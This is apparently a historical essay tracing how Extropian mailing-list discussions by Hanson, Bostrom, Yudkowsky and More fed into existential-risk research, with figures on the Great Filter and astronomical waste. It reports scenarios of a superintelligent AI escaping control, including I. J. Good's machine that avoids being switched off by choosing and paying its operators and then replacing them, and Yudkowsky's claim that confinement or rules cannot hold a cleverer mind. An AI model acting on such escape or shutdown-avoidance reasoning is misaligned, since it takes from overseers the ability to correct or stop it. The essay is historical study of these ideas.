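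Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* names nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and concludes that AI developers must outrace it. He defines failure as any event that permanently prevents the singularity by destroying all intelligent life in the solar system, and counts billions of deaths as "at least a partial failure". His strategy makes sense only if AI is less dangerous than nanotechnology. In August 1999 he was still writing cheerfully that, with a seed AI loose on the Internet and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to it, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

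The tone is different a year later, in a September 2000 thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" On 5 September a member calling himself Zero Powers supposed that a superior mind would resent dealing with people's "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that an evolved human being would feel this way, but an AI would not unless somebody gave it those feelings. Finney argued the same day that programmers would have to direct an early AI because it could not choose its own goals, and Yudkowsky agreed. Two days later another member asked why an AI would bother to exterminate billions of people. Yudkowsky replied that it would have no motive. The danger, he said, was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would "use us for spare parts".

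He had mentioned spare atoms in 1998 too, but now he was working on how to prevent it. On 29 September he quoted a definition of Friendly behaviour from a work in progress. A Friendly AI would avoid destroying or changing any sentient being without its permission, and would try to fulfil legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences. Two years earlier he had wanted programmers to impose no goals.

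He had not fully given up his old view. On 6 September he wrote that if there was an objective morality, the AI would discard the programmers' suggestions anyway, and that if there was none, its existential questions would have no answers and would cause no trouble. Friendliness was a safeguard in case he had been wrong about ethics. In early 2001 he told the list that he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI. Judging by his own words, he changed his view between March 1999, when he still put speed first, and early 2001, and had probably made most of the change by September 2000.

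The small paper Yudkowsky had started that September grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it came from. He announced it to the list on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In the abstract of the published version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treats building a superhuman mind and making sure it benefits the world as separate problems. In 1998 he had expected that solving the first would also solve the second. He still meant to build the AI himself. He later told visitors to his website to assume that anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier was by a different person with the same name.

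## What did Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky carry into research on existential risk?

In August 1996 Hanson used the list to announce the first version of his Great Filter essay. In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky posted a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* there, and Bostrom posted the abstract of his paper defining existential risk. Of the four works that matter most here, only Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* has no known early version on the list.

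### The Great Filter

Hanson starts from the fact that the sky looks dead. Life on Earth spreads into every place where it can live, and he expects some of our descendants to do the same with planets and stars, even if most prefer to stay at home. Other civilisations should behave in the same way, and within a million years they could visibly change whole stars. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced one that did. Hanson concludes that almost nothing gets all the way from dead matter to a civilisation spreading through space. He lists nine steps on the way and says that the list is not complete:

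1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonies

Life has to take every step, so the probabilities multiply. Hanson later divides the biological steps more finely and counts eleven hard steps in all. If the chance of passing each is about one in 100, the chance of passing all eleven is about one in 10²². The visible universe has roughly 10²² stars, so those odds would be enough to explain why we see nobody else.

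In this illustration, ten of the steps are behind us, and the eleventh is whether we destroy ourselves. Suppose biologists find that one of the ten was easy, for example because life also began independently on Mars. We would still see no sign of other civilizations, so the other steps must account for the missing factor of 100. If the last step accounts for all of it, our chance of survival drops from one in 100 to one in 10,000. This is why Hanson thought that finding life elsewhere would be bad news.

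Building on work by Brandon Carter, Hanson argued that the early steps could have been hard even though fossils show that life appeared fairly soon after Earth cooled. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks normally take 36 seconds, six minutes, one hour, ten hours and 100 hours. The person will nearly always fail. But in the rare cases where they succeed, the one-hour lock takes 12 minutes on average, and the ten-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each. Similarly, we live on a planet where every step so far has succeeded, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from how quickly it happened.

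Hanson worked out much of this publicly on the list. On 19 August John K. Clark forwarded his own summary of the essay to two lists. He counted seven steps, which did not include the star system or sexual reproduction. The next day Hanson apologised for changing the text so much that any ten readers had probably read ten different versions. On 22 August he posted a new passage about the speed of evolution and said he had made a lot of progress in the previous day.

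The surviving text is dated 15 September 1998 at the top and 15 September 1996 at the bottom. The earlier date is probably right for nearly all of it. On 10 October 1996 Forrest Bishop criticised a passage from the September version, and the surviving text has an almost identical passage. None of the essay's 65 references is later than 1996.

Hanson drew practical conclusions that were unusual for an Extropian. If much of the filter lay ahead, he thought people might protect ecosystems even at a substantial cost to economic growth, and be especially cautious about physics experiments that could destroy the world. On 21 September 1996 he replied to a member called Hara Ra, who had suggested that the filter might be ahead of us and had mentioned grey goo. Hanson wrote that this was a terrifying prospect for an Extropian and that, if it was true, "we should become obsessively focused on finding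 and avoiding disaster scenarios". But he thought it unlikely that the filter was ahead. In the essay he says that most of it is probably in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, which is behind us.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Hanson's argument gives a reason to worry about the future but does not identify the danger. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) tried to list the dangers and explain what they had in common. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would affect each person). People can recover from or cope with an "endurable" risk, while a "terminal" risk kills them or permanently ruins their chance of the kind of life they hope for.

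| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Somebody steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided existential disasters into four classes, taking two of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

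- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches** leave human beings alive but permanently unable to become posthuman. For example, a world government might stop technological progress for good.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world that contains only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might make itself superhuman before anyone else could, and then run everything to suit itself.
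- **Whimpers** are slow. Posthuman minds that copy themselves might compete until only those that waste nothing on play, art or other "hobbies" are left.

Bostrom's classes depend on a transhumanist view of what humanity is for. A world where people lived happily for a million years with the technology of 2001 would count as a kind of crunch he calls "technological arrest". He refers readers to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, of which he was the main author, for the meaning of "posthuman". Someone who rejected transhumanism could accept everything he says about bangs and still doubt that technological arrest would be a disaster.

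Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease. Accidental grey goo is sixth, and asteroids are tenth. The order matches what he had told the mailing list in 1997, when he was planning a paper on nanotechnology. He again discussed "active shields" and argued that destructive machines would probably be easier to build than a defence against them. For this he cited Drexler's book and other published work, but not the mailing-list discussion.

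Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. For anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, he proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome," where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted this with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so the worst case is always that everyone dies soon. Under maximin, he said, we should therefore all start partying, because the rule favours whatever is best if the end is near.

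Bostrom's main practical proposal was "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments might not be able to ban self-replicating machines, but they could fund defences against them first. He thought other states should be prepared to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to control a technology that could kill everyone.

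Bostrom gave an early version of the paper as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, in April 2001. In a note on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments on an expanded version and wondered whether it could become a Foresight white paper. He also sent an abstract to the Extropians' list, no later than 28 May 2001, the date of the archive copy. In it he describes existential risks as threats to "the survival of intelligent life" or ones that could ruin "the potential of human civilization for all time to come". The published abstract has "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of "intelligent life". Bostrom therefore had both parts of the idea by May 2001, about ten months before the paper came out.

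### Astronomical waste and the case for safety

Maxipok depends on the claim that an existential disaster is far worse than any other. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to show how much worse by calculating how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources of one star could power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. All the stars together could therefore manage 10⁵⁵.
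3. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ possible lives. There are about three billion seconds in a century, so this comes to roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

Some readers will doubt that a computer can run a mind, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological people. If each star supported ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and a delay of one second would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

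Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though the argument seems to favour the speed Yudkowsky had wanted in the 1990s. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions can probably change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of ten years wastes one hundred-millionth of them, but extinction wastes them all. A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom writes that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

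The argument works best for a utilitarian who counts every possible future life equally. Bostrom says it also works for many other views, as long as they add up the welfare of different people and don't heavily discount the future. The exact numbers hardly matter, because if the supercluster could hold a million times fewer people, delay and extinction would each lose a million times fewer lives, and the ratio between the two losses would be the same.

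It matters much more whether people who might never exist should count. Bostrom estimates that if we have duties only to people who are alive now or will exist anyway, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss on the same scale as world poverty or disease. But he adds that some people alive today might survive long enough to share in the settlement of space, and thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below one per cent. Someone who accepted only these duties would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrived, so speed would matter as well as safety.

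This is close to the position of More and the other Extropians who looked forward to living indefinitely. *Astronomical Waste* therefore explains why two people who want to settle the galaxy can disagree about whether to hurry. Bostrom's conclusion that safety nearly always comes first depends on a moral premise that the *Extropian Principles* do not contain.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* is about only one of Bostrom's dangers. He argued that programmers could not keep a superhuman AI Friendly by locking it up or giving it rules meant to be unbreakable, because a much cleverer mind would find a way round them. He thought it would already be too late if an AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly.

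Yudkowsky also repeated his point from the list that an AI would not have human faults such as resentment unless somebody put them there. He wrote that such complicated products of evolution would no more appear in a program by themselves than pizza would grow on palm trees. But kindness would not appear by itself either, so somebody had to design it.

Because programmers make mistakes, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat their instructions as evidence about what Friendliness is, not as its definition, and to correct them if they turn out to be wrong. He imagined a planet where one party insists on driving on the left and another on the right, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side was safer and use it, even if its programmers had told it to use the other.

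In 2001, Yudkowsky optimistically expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he revised his account of what a Friendly AI should try to do.

Yudkowsky kept a version history, so the early versions are easy to date. Version 0.9 started to circulate "in transhumanist community" on 18 April 2001, and he announced it to the Extropians the same day. In the announcement, he asked readers to check the list of common questions before they sent comments. He had collected the questions from mailing lists "over the years". Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

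Bostrom read the draft in time to cite "Friendly AI 0.9" twice in his own paper. One citation follows his example of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky uses almost the same example in version 1.0, where the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers.

Bostrom seems to have influenced Yudkowsky in turn. In version 1.0 Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk and notes that badly programmed superintelligence is fourth of Bostrom's eleven "bangs". The surviving copy is a later reissue that dates Bostrom's paper to 2002, when it was published, so the exact wording needs checking against a copy from 2001. But Bostrom's abstract had reached the list by 28 May, so Yudkowsky could easily have read the paper by June.

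### The notes and acknowledgements, counted

People count as Extropians in the table if a dated record shows that they wrote for the magazine, posted to the list or organised a conference. The numbers are minimums, because some of the others may also have posted.

| Work | References | By Extropians | People thanked | Of whom Extropians | Earlier version on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Filter" | 65 | 4 (2 by Hanson himself) | 16 | 7 | Yes, August 1996 |
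| *Existential Risks* | 104 | 33 (15 by Bostrom himself) | 19 | 2 | Abstract, by 28 May 2001 |
| *Astronomical Waste* | 12 | 6 (3 by Bostrom himself) | 5 | 1 | None known |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 20 | 4 (1 by Yudkowsky himself) | None listed | – | Yes, 18 April 2001 |

The Great Filter has the most Extropians in its acknowledgements but the smallest share of them in its references. Hanson thanks seven people who demonstrably used the list: Bostrom, Clark, Forste, Hara Ra, Sandberg, Sullivan and Michael Wiik. He also thanks Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Apart from himself, the only Extropian he cites is Drexler, for two items on nanotechnology. Most of the other references are by biologists and astronomers. The Finney he cites is Ben Finney, who edited a book on migration to the stars, not Hal Finney. So Hanson found readers and critics on the list, but he got most of his facts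 elsewhere.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom cites eight works by Hanson, more than by anyone except himself. Two of them, Hanson's article on uploading and the 1998 discussion of Vinge, come from *Extropy* or its online successor. The other Extropians he cites are Drexler and Moravec (three works each), Ralph Merkle (two), and Yudkowsky and Alexander Chislenko (one each). Citing Drexler's or Moravec's books proves little about the Extropians, since anyone interested in the subject would have read them. The works by Hanson, Yudkowsky and Chislenko are better evidence, because several were working papers or web pages that few people outside these circles would have known.

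The people Bostrom thanks in 2002 are a more mixed group. They include Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, but also Leslie, the ethicist Peter Singer and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had recently called for a halt to some research. Bostrom also thanks Curt Adams, whom Hanson had thanked for help with the Great Filter. By 2003 Hanson is the only Extropian among the five people Bostrom thanks in *Astronomical Waste*. At least two of the other four, John Broome and Roger Crisp, were academic moral philosophers, and the British Academy paid for the work.

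Yudkowsky's references include six works of fiction. His separate reading list recommends Greg Egan's *Quarantine*, the novel he had praised to More in 1997. Drexler and Ben Goertzel supplied quotations praising the book. The text includes no acknowledgements, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he can't recall who first suggested one definition. Other ideas from the mailing lists may have reached the text in the same way, but nobody can count them without names.

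### From the list to Oxford and Berkeley

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. That August Bostrom told the Extropians list that its first task would mainly be education, including "developing our own thinking". He wanted risks and downsides, and strategies for minimising them, to have "a much more prominent place within transhumanism". The association also started the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published Bostrom's *Existential Risks* in March 2002, when he was at Yale.

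Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the Atkinses provided its early funding. Its original purpose was to build a superhuman AI, so *Creating Friendly AI* was a design document as well as a warning. Yudkowsky also ran SL4, an email list for people already comfortable with the idea of superhuman minds. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he invented to measure how much future technology a person could consider calmly.

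Atkins was also active on the Extropians list. In February 2002, Hal Finney was discussing how the world might end, and thought the most likely ways for humanity to die out within a century were biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway AI. Atkins replied that Bostrom's paper was "one of the more definitive works in this area", and signed his message for the Singularity Institute. In less than a year, the paper had gone from a draft on the list to a work recommended there. The exchange does not show that Atkins first met Yudkowsky through the Extropians.

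In the institute's early years, most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists who considered rogue AI a greater threat than nuclear, biological or nanotechnological weapons. The investor Peter Thiel later became a major donor. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is now in Berkeley.

James Martin and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supported Bostrom's work at Oxford, were not Extropians. Bostrom became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which he circulated in draft in 2007, gives his address as the institute, the philosophy faculty and the James Martin 21st Century School. Martin, a writer on computing, had paid for the school. Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, was later a large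 funder of the institute.

Several Extropians joined Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Anders Sandberg became a researcher there, and Hanson became a research associate while he taught economics in Virginia. Centauri Dreams (2013), a website on interstellar travel, described Hanson's work with Bostrom at the institute and explained the Great Filter as a possible clue to humanity's future. The journal *Global Policy* published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), a revised account of the whole subject. Its abstract repeats the main point of *Astronomical Waste*, that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

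Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, connected the two institutions. It began in 2006 with support from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers. In late 2008 they argued there about how quickly an AI could improve itself, a question they had debated on the list ten years earlier. Hanson still expected gradual change, and Yudkowsky still expected it to be sudden. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), whose title page gives Hanson's post at Oxford and Yudkowsky's at MIRI.

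Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009 and moved his essays there from the blog. Wei Dai was among the old Extropians who joined him, but most readers by then were much too young to have been on the Extropians list in the 1990s. According to a copy of Yudkowsky's Wikipedia article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his work on runaway AI also influenced Bostrom.

This shows that people moved from the list into research on existential risk. It is weaker evidence that their ideas came with them, since people can keep their friends and still change their opinions.

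### What the documents prove about influence

Hanson's influence on Bostrom is very well documented. Bostrom read Hanson's Great Filter essay in draft in 1996, criticised it on the list, and cited it in 2002 as one of the few indirect ways to estimate the chance of an existential disaster. In a footnote to *Where Are They?*, a later essay on extraterrestrial life, he says he borrowed the term "Great Filter" from Hanson. Bostrom also influenced Hanson's essay, since Hanson added one of Bostrom's points to it on the day Bostrom made it.

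The 2001 exchange between Bostrom and Yudkowsky also gets the top grade, at least for Bostrom, who cites a numbered draft. These citations prove that each man used the other's work, but both had been writing about superintelligence for years, so either might have taken up AI or extinction without it.

These four works name hardly any forerunners. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cited people they knew, often within months of the cited work, and none of the four includes a history of the Extropians.

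Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction. In the Great Filter essay, Hanson had already treated "permanently banning colonization" as an alternative to humanity destroying itself, because either would stop our descendants from spreading. Bostrom knew the essay well and may have got the idea there, but he does not say so, and Hanson never turned it into a general category.

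Bostrom also echoes Yudkowsky on which technology should come first. In version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that safe AI would reduce the danger of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger of AI. Bostrom makes the same comparison in 2002 and also concludes that superintelligence should come early. The draft he cites had a section on AI "relative to other technologies", but he does not cite it at this point. The resemblance is fairly specific, though both men had also read Moravec. lukeprog, in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, credits Moravec with arguing in 1988 that people should rush towards dangerous machines because they would help against other dangers.

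*Astronomical Waste* has the weakest connection to the Extropians. Bostrom opens it with stars wasting "our great common endowment of negentropy". Tom Bell had rejected the word "negentropy" when he chose "extropy", but physicists use it too. Hanson commented on the paper, but there is no record of what he said. There is no trace of the paper's calculation on the Extropians' list before 2003. This is weak evidence that it wasn't discussed there, because the archives may have a gap before October 2003, and Bostrom would have been asking people to read his drafts during that period.

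## How much of existential-risk thought came from outside, and did the Extropians resist it?

Many of the arguments about extinction in the papers of Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were in print before the Extropians' list opened in 1991. Max More, the movement's founder, has spent decades opposing the kind of caution that those arguments seem to call for. The Extropians may therefore have contributed little more than a place to discuss these ideas.

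### Extinction in the nuclear age

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Their manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) count it among the forerunners of existential-risk research. The passage they quote is about how people would die, most of them slowly, and not about why losing everyone would be worse than losing nearly everyone.

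The journalist Jonathan Schell took up that question in "The Fate of the Earth", which *The New Yorker* ran in 1982. He argued that extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born, and that nobody had the right to run even a small risk of it. A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the number of future people at 500 trillion, assuming that humanity could last another ten million years on Earth, with five billion people living in each century. Extinction would therefore take about a million times as many lives as a war that killed 500 million people and left the rest to carry on.

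In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, even though, in a world of five billion people, the smaller war would kill 4.95 billion and the larger one only 50 million more. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so nearly all of human history could lie ahead of the survivors.

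Between them, Schell, Sagan and Parfit had already made most of the moral case in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom's main addition was to count the people who could live around other stars. According to Beard and Torres, he built on the work of the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who had estimated that each century's delay in settling space would prevent about 10⁴⁶ possible lives. The underlying premise, that a world with more happy people is better, dates from the Victorian era. Henry Sidgwick concluded from it that human extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian. Jan Narveson, whose *The Libertarian Idea* was on More's reading list, was a well-known opponent of the premise. He wrote that utilitarians want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

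There is little sign that the list took the moral case from Schell, Sagan or Parfit. In 2000 More named Sagan as one of his intellectual inspirations while complaining that an opponent had quoted Sagan against him, but he did not mention the 500 trillion figure. More very probably knew Parfit's book, a standard work on personal identity, which was the subject of More's doctorate. But the comparison of the two wars comes in the book's last pages, and no known post by a list member from the 1990s uses it. Bostrom quoted it in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

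Politics may be part of the reason. Many of the scientists who warned about extinction also called for some kind of world government, and Einstein wanted a supranational organisation to have sole possession of nuclear weapons. The biologist Paul Ehrlich worked with Sagan to publicise nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause famine. He had also written *The Population Bomb*, and Julian Simon, whom the Extropians admired, made his name by arguing against Ehrlich. A reader who knew Ehrlich through Simon's criticism would not have been inclined to trust his warnings about nuclear winter.

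### Carter, Leslie and Good

The Extropians' debt to Brandon Carter and John Leslie is much easier to document. Bostrom credited both men with the doomsday argument, and Hanson built on Carter's work in the Great Filter essay. Neither Carter nor Leslie had any known part in the movement, so the doomsday argument came from outside. List members discussed it at length and cited it properly.

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie also surveyed the ways humanity might die out, from war and disease to nanotechnology, intelligent machines and physics experiments. He guessed that we had perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries. Bostrom's ranking of eleven "bangs" is a similar survey. Beard and Torres find in both works a method they call "etiological", in which researchers sort disasters by cause, trace the steps from cause to catastrophe, and look for a step they can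 block. They also say that earlier writers tended to study one threat at a time, but Leslie's book is an exception, and so is Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which they mention themselves.

The statistician I. J. Good had got surprisingly far by himself in thinking about artificial intelligence. According to lukeprog, Good wrote in 1959 that a machine that could design a better one would set off an "explosion", which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he called for an association to study the subject and explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1982 he suggested that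 people might have to build the machine before they had solved ethics, and then ask it for the solution.

That last suggestion closely resembles Yudkowsky's belief in 1998 that a superhuman mind would find the true morality by itself. There is no evidence that he got it from Good. List members knew of Good, since Hanson invited him to comment on Vinge's singularity in 1998, and Vinge's 1993 essay quotes him on the intelligence explosion. Anyone who read the essay therefore met Good's main idea, though not his later papers. When Wei Dai doubted that lukeprog's timeline was worth the trouble, lukeprog answered that it could help people judge how often others had reached the same conclusions independently. Yudkowsky may well have reached Good's conclusion on his own.

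The other half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of potential without anybody dying, is hard to find in any of these writers. Beard and Torres treat it as one of his main innovations and trace it to his transhumanism. His definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", whereas Russell and Einstein had written of the human race. Someone who hopes that people will turn into something better would not necessarily see the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a disaster.

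List members needed this distinction in ordinary argument. In March 2000 a subscriber, M. E. Smith, predicted that many of them would dislike a new magazine article because its author thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Another member began a reply to Smith by picking out one meaning of the phrase, the end of "humanity as we know it".

### More's answer to Bill Joy

The article was Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of *Wired* for April 2000. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that everyone should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them.

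Members of the list disagreed about the essay. One called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff", in a message that More quoted on 14 March. Ken Clements, who had just read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event". More had not read it yet, but he belonged to a private email group that included Joy, and he offered to pass on members' questions and criticisms and credit them.

More's own answer, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), is dated 7 May. Eleven days later More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, sent the list the press release about it. He argued as follows:

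1. Six billion people will never all agree to give up technologies that promise cures, wealth and military power. Governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect.
2. If only responsible people stop, the technologies pass to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Partial relinquishment is therefore more dangerous than none.
3. Open societies should instead speed up, and work on defences at the same time.
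4. Delay kills people too, because those whom the new medicine could have saved go on dying of disease and old age.

More conceded that extinction would be an "utterly rotten" result and that nanotechnology and runaway AI were real dangers, though he dismissed genetic engineering as insignificant by comparison. He wanted more thought about how to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI". He also approved of giving up particular designs where safer ones existed, such as the nanomachines Drexler had recommended, which stop working unless they are supplied with an ingredient that is rare in nature. But he thought less careful developers would ignore such rules.

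More's case against a ban is strong. The step from there to general acceleration is weaker, because it works only if defences keep up with weapons. Bostrom doubted that they would, and wanted to speed up only the protective technologies.

The two men differed more deeply over what makes extinction bad. More wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". Over 50 million people died each year around 2000, and at that rate deaths would equal the whole population of the time in about 120 years. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves, ageing is nearly as bad, and it is certain. But this leaves out Parfit's point that nobody follows after a sudden extinction, whereas when people die one by one, others are born and history continues. Whether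 ageing is a comparable disaster depends on whether the loss of people who would have lived later counts.

More also denied that survival was the highest value. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man can be overcome and scorns those who ask how man can be preserved, and he called "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds, he wrote, it might still be the wrong choice for anyone who valued knowledge and progress. This would be hard to reconcile with Bostrom's maxipok rule. Bostrom could answer that preventing disaster keeps knowledge and progress possible, and that his definition already counts a future without them as a failure.

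### The Proactionary Principle

More's dynamic optimism is compatible with taking precautions, but it offers little help in deciding which ones to take. In 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online "Vital Progress Summit", whose speakers included Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. The discussions there led to a rule for such decisions. More presented the rule in *The Proactionary Principle* as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties.

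Under the version of the precautionary principle that More mainly attacked, people should take precautions against a possible harm even before science has established the cause, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. More objected that this assumes the worst about new technology and assumes that a ban has no drawbacks. Such a rule, applied consistently in the past, would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

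His alternative puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. People should deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones, count the benefits they would lose, and consider restrictions only where an activity's possible impact has "both significant probability and severity". When choosing between restrictions, they should put human and other intelligent life first, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones.

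These priorities conflict over existential risk. Extinction is irreversible and kills everyone, so it should rank near the top. But a threat that can happen only once is never "known and proven" beforehand, and in 2004 dangerous AI was also distant and uncertain. More also says to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, so the ranking depends on whom people count. Suppose a disease will certainly kill a million people next year, while a new technology has a one in 100,000 chance of killing all six billion. The expected number of deaths from the technology is 60,000, so the disease comes first. If the calculation includes Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the expected loss is five billion lives, and the technology comes first.

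More also preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, and wrote that people learn by acting. Two years earlier, Bostrom had argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. More does not answer this objection in his text. He kept working on the principle, and in November 2005 he asked the successor list for comments on an "almost-final version" (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*).

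### Whether a hostile venue can still spread an idea

The movement gave space to people who worried about the risks, despite More's views. His institute put Yudkowsky on its 2001 panel, a year after the reply to Joy. Bostrom told the list in 1998 that transhumanists should pay more attention to risks, which suggests that they weren't already doing so, but nobody prevented him from saying it there.

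Opposition also sometimes improved the arguments. The clearest case is *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky answered questions raised on mailing lists. Finney's objections made Bostrom clarify the doomsday argument. More's objections to a sudden singularity had less visible effect, since Yudkowsky still expected one.

The charge that Extropian doctrine discouraged worry is largely true of More. This does not refute the idea that the Extropians linked transhumanism to the study of existential risk, but it limits how much credit their doctrine deserves, because the members who took extinction most seriously did so partly by arguing against the movement's optimism.

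### More and the AI pessimists

Since 2023 More has opposed the campaign of his old subscriber Yudkowsky to stop advanced AI. That spring the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky wrote that a pause was not enough. More replied in an essay that "the 6-month moratorium is a terrible idea" (quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, Cannon 2023). He expected China and Russia to ignore a pause, and thought that faster computers would accumulate during it and cause a sudden jump when it ended. He also repeated the argument from 2000 that delay would hold back medicine. His concessions were again specific: Cannon reports that he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems and preferred AI built for special purposes.

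In a second essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", More used the vocabulary of the people he was criticising. He cited the essayist Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold and each independently has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.4 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 43 per cent, so the estimate is small only for people who already doubt several of the conditions.

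The futurist David Wood (2023) raised a different objection in *The rise of AI*. He pointed out that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, so the probabilities should add up rather than shrink. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, give a total chance of nearly 10 per cent.

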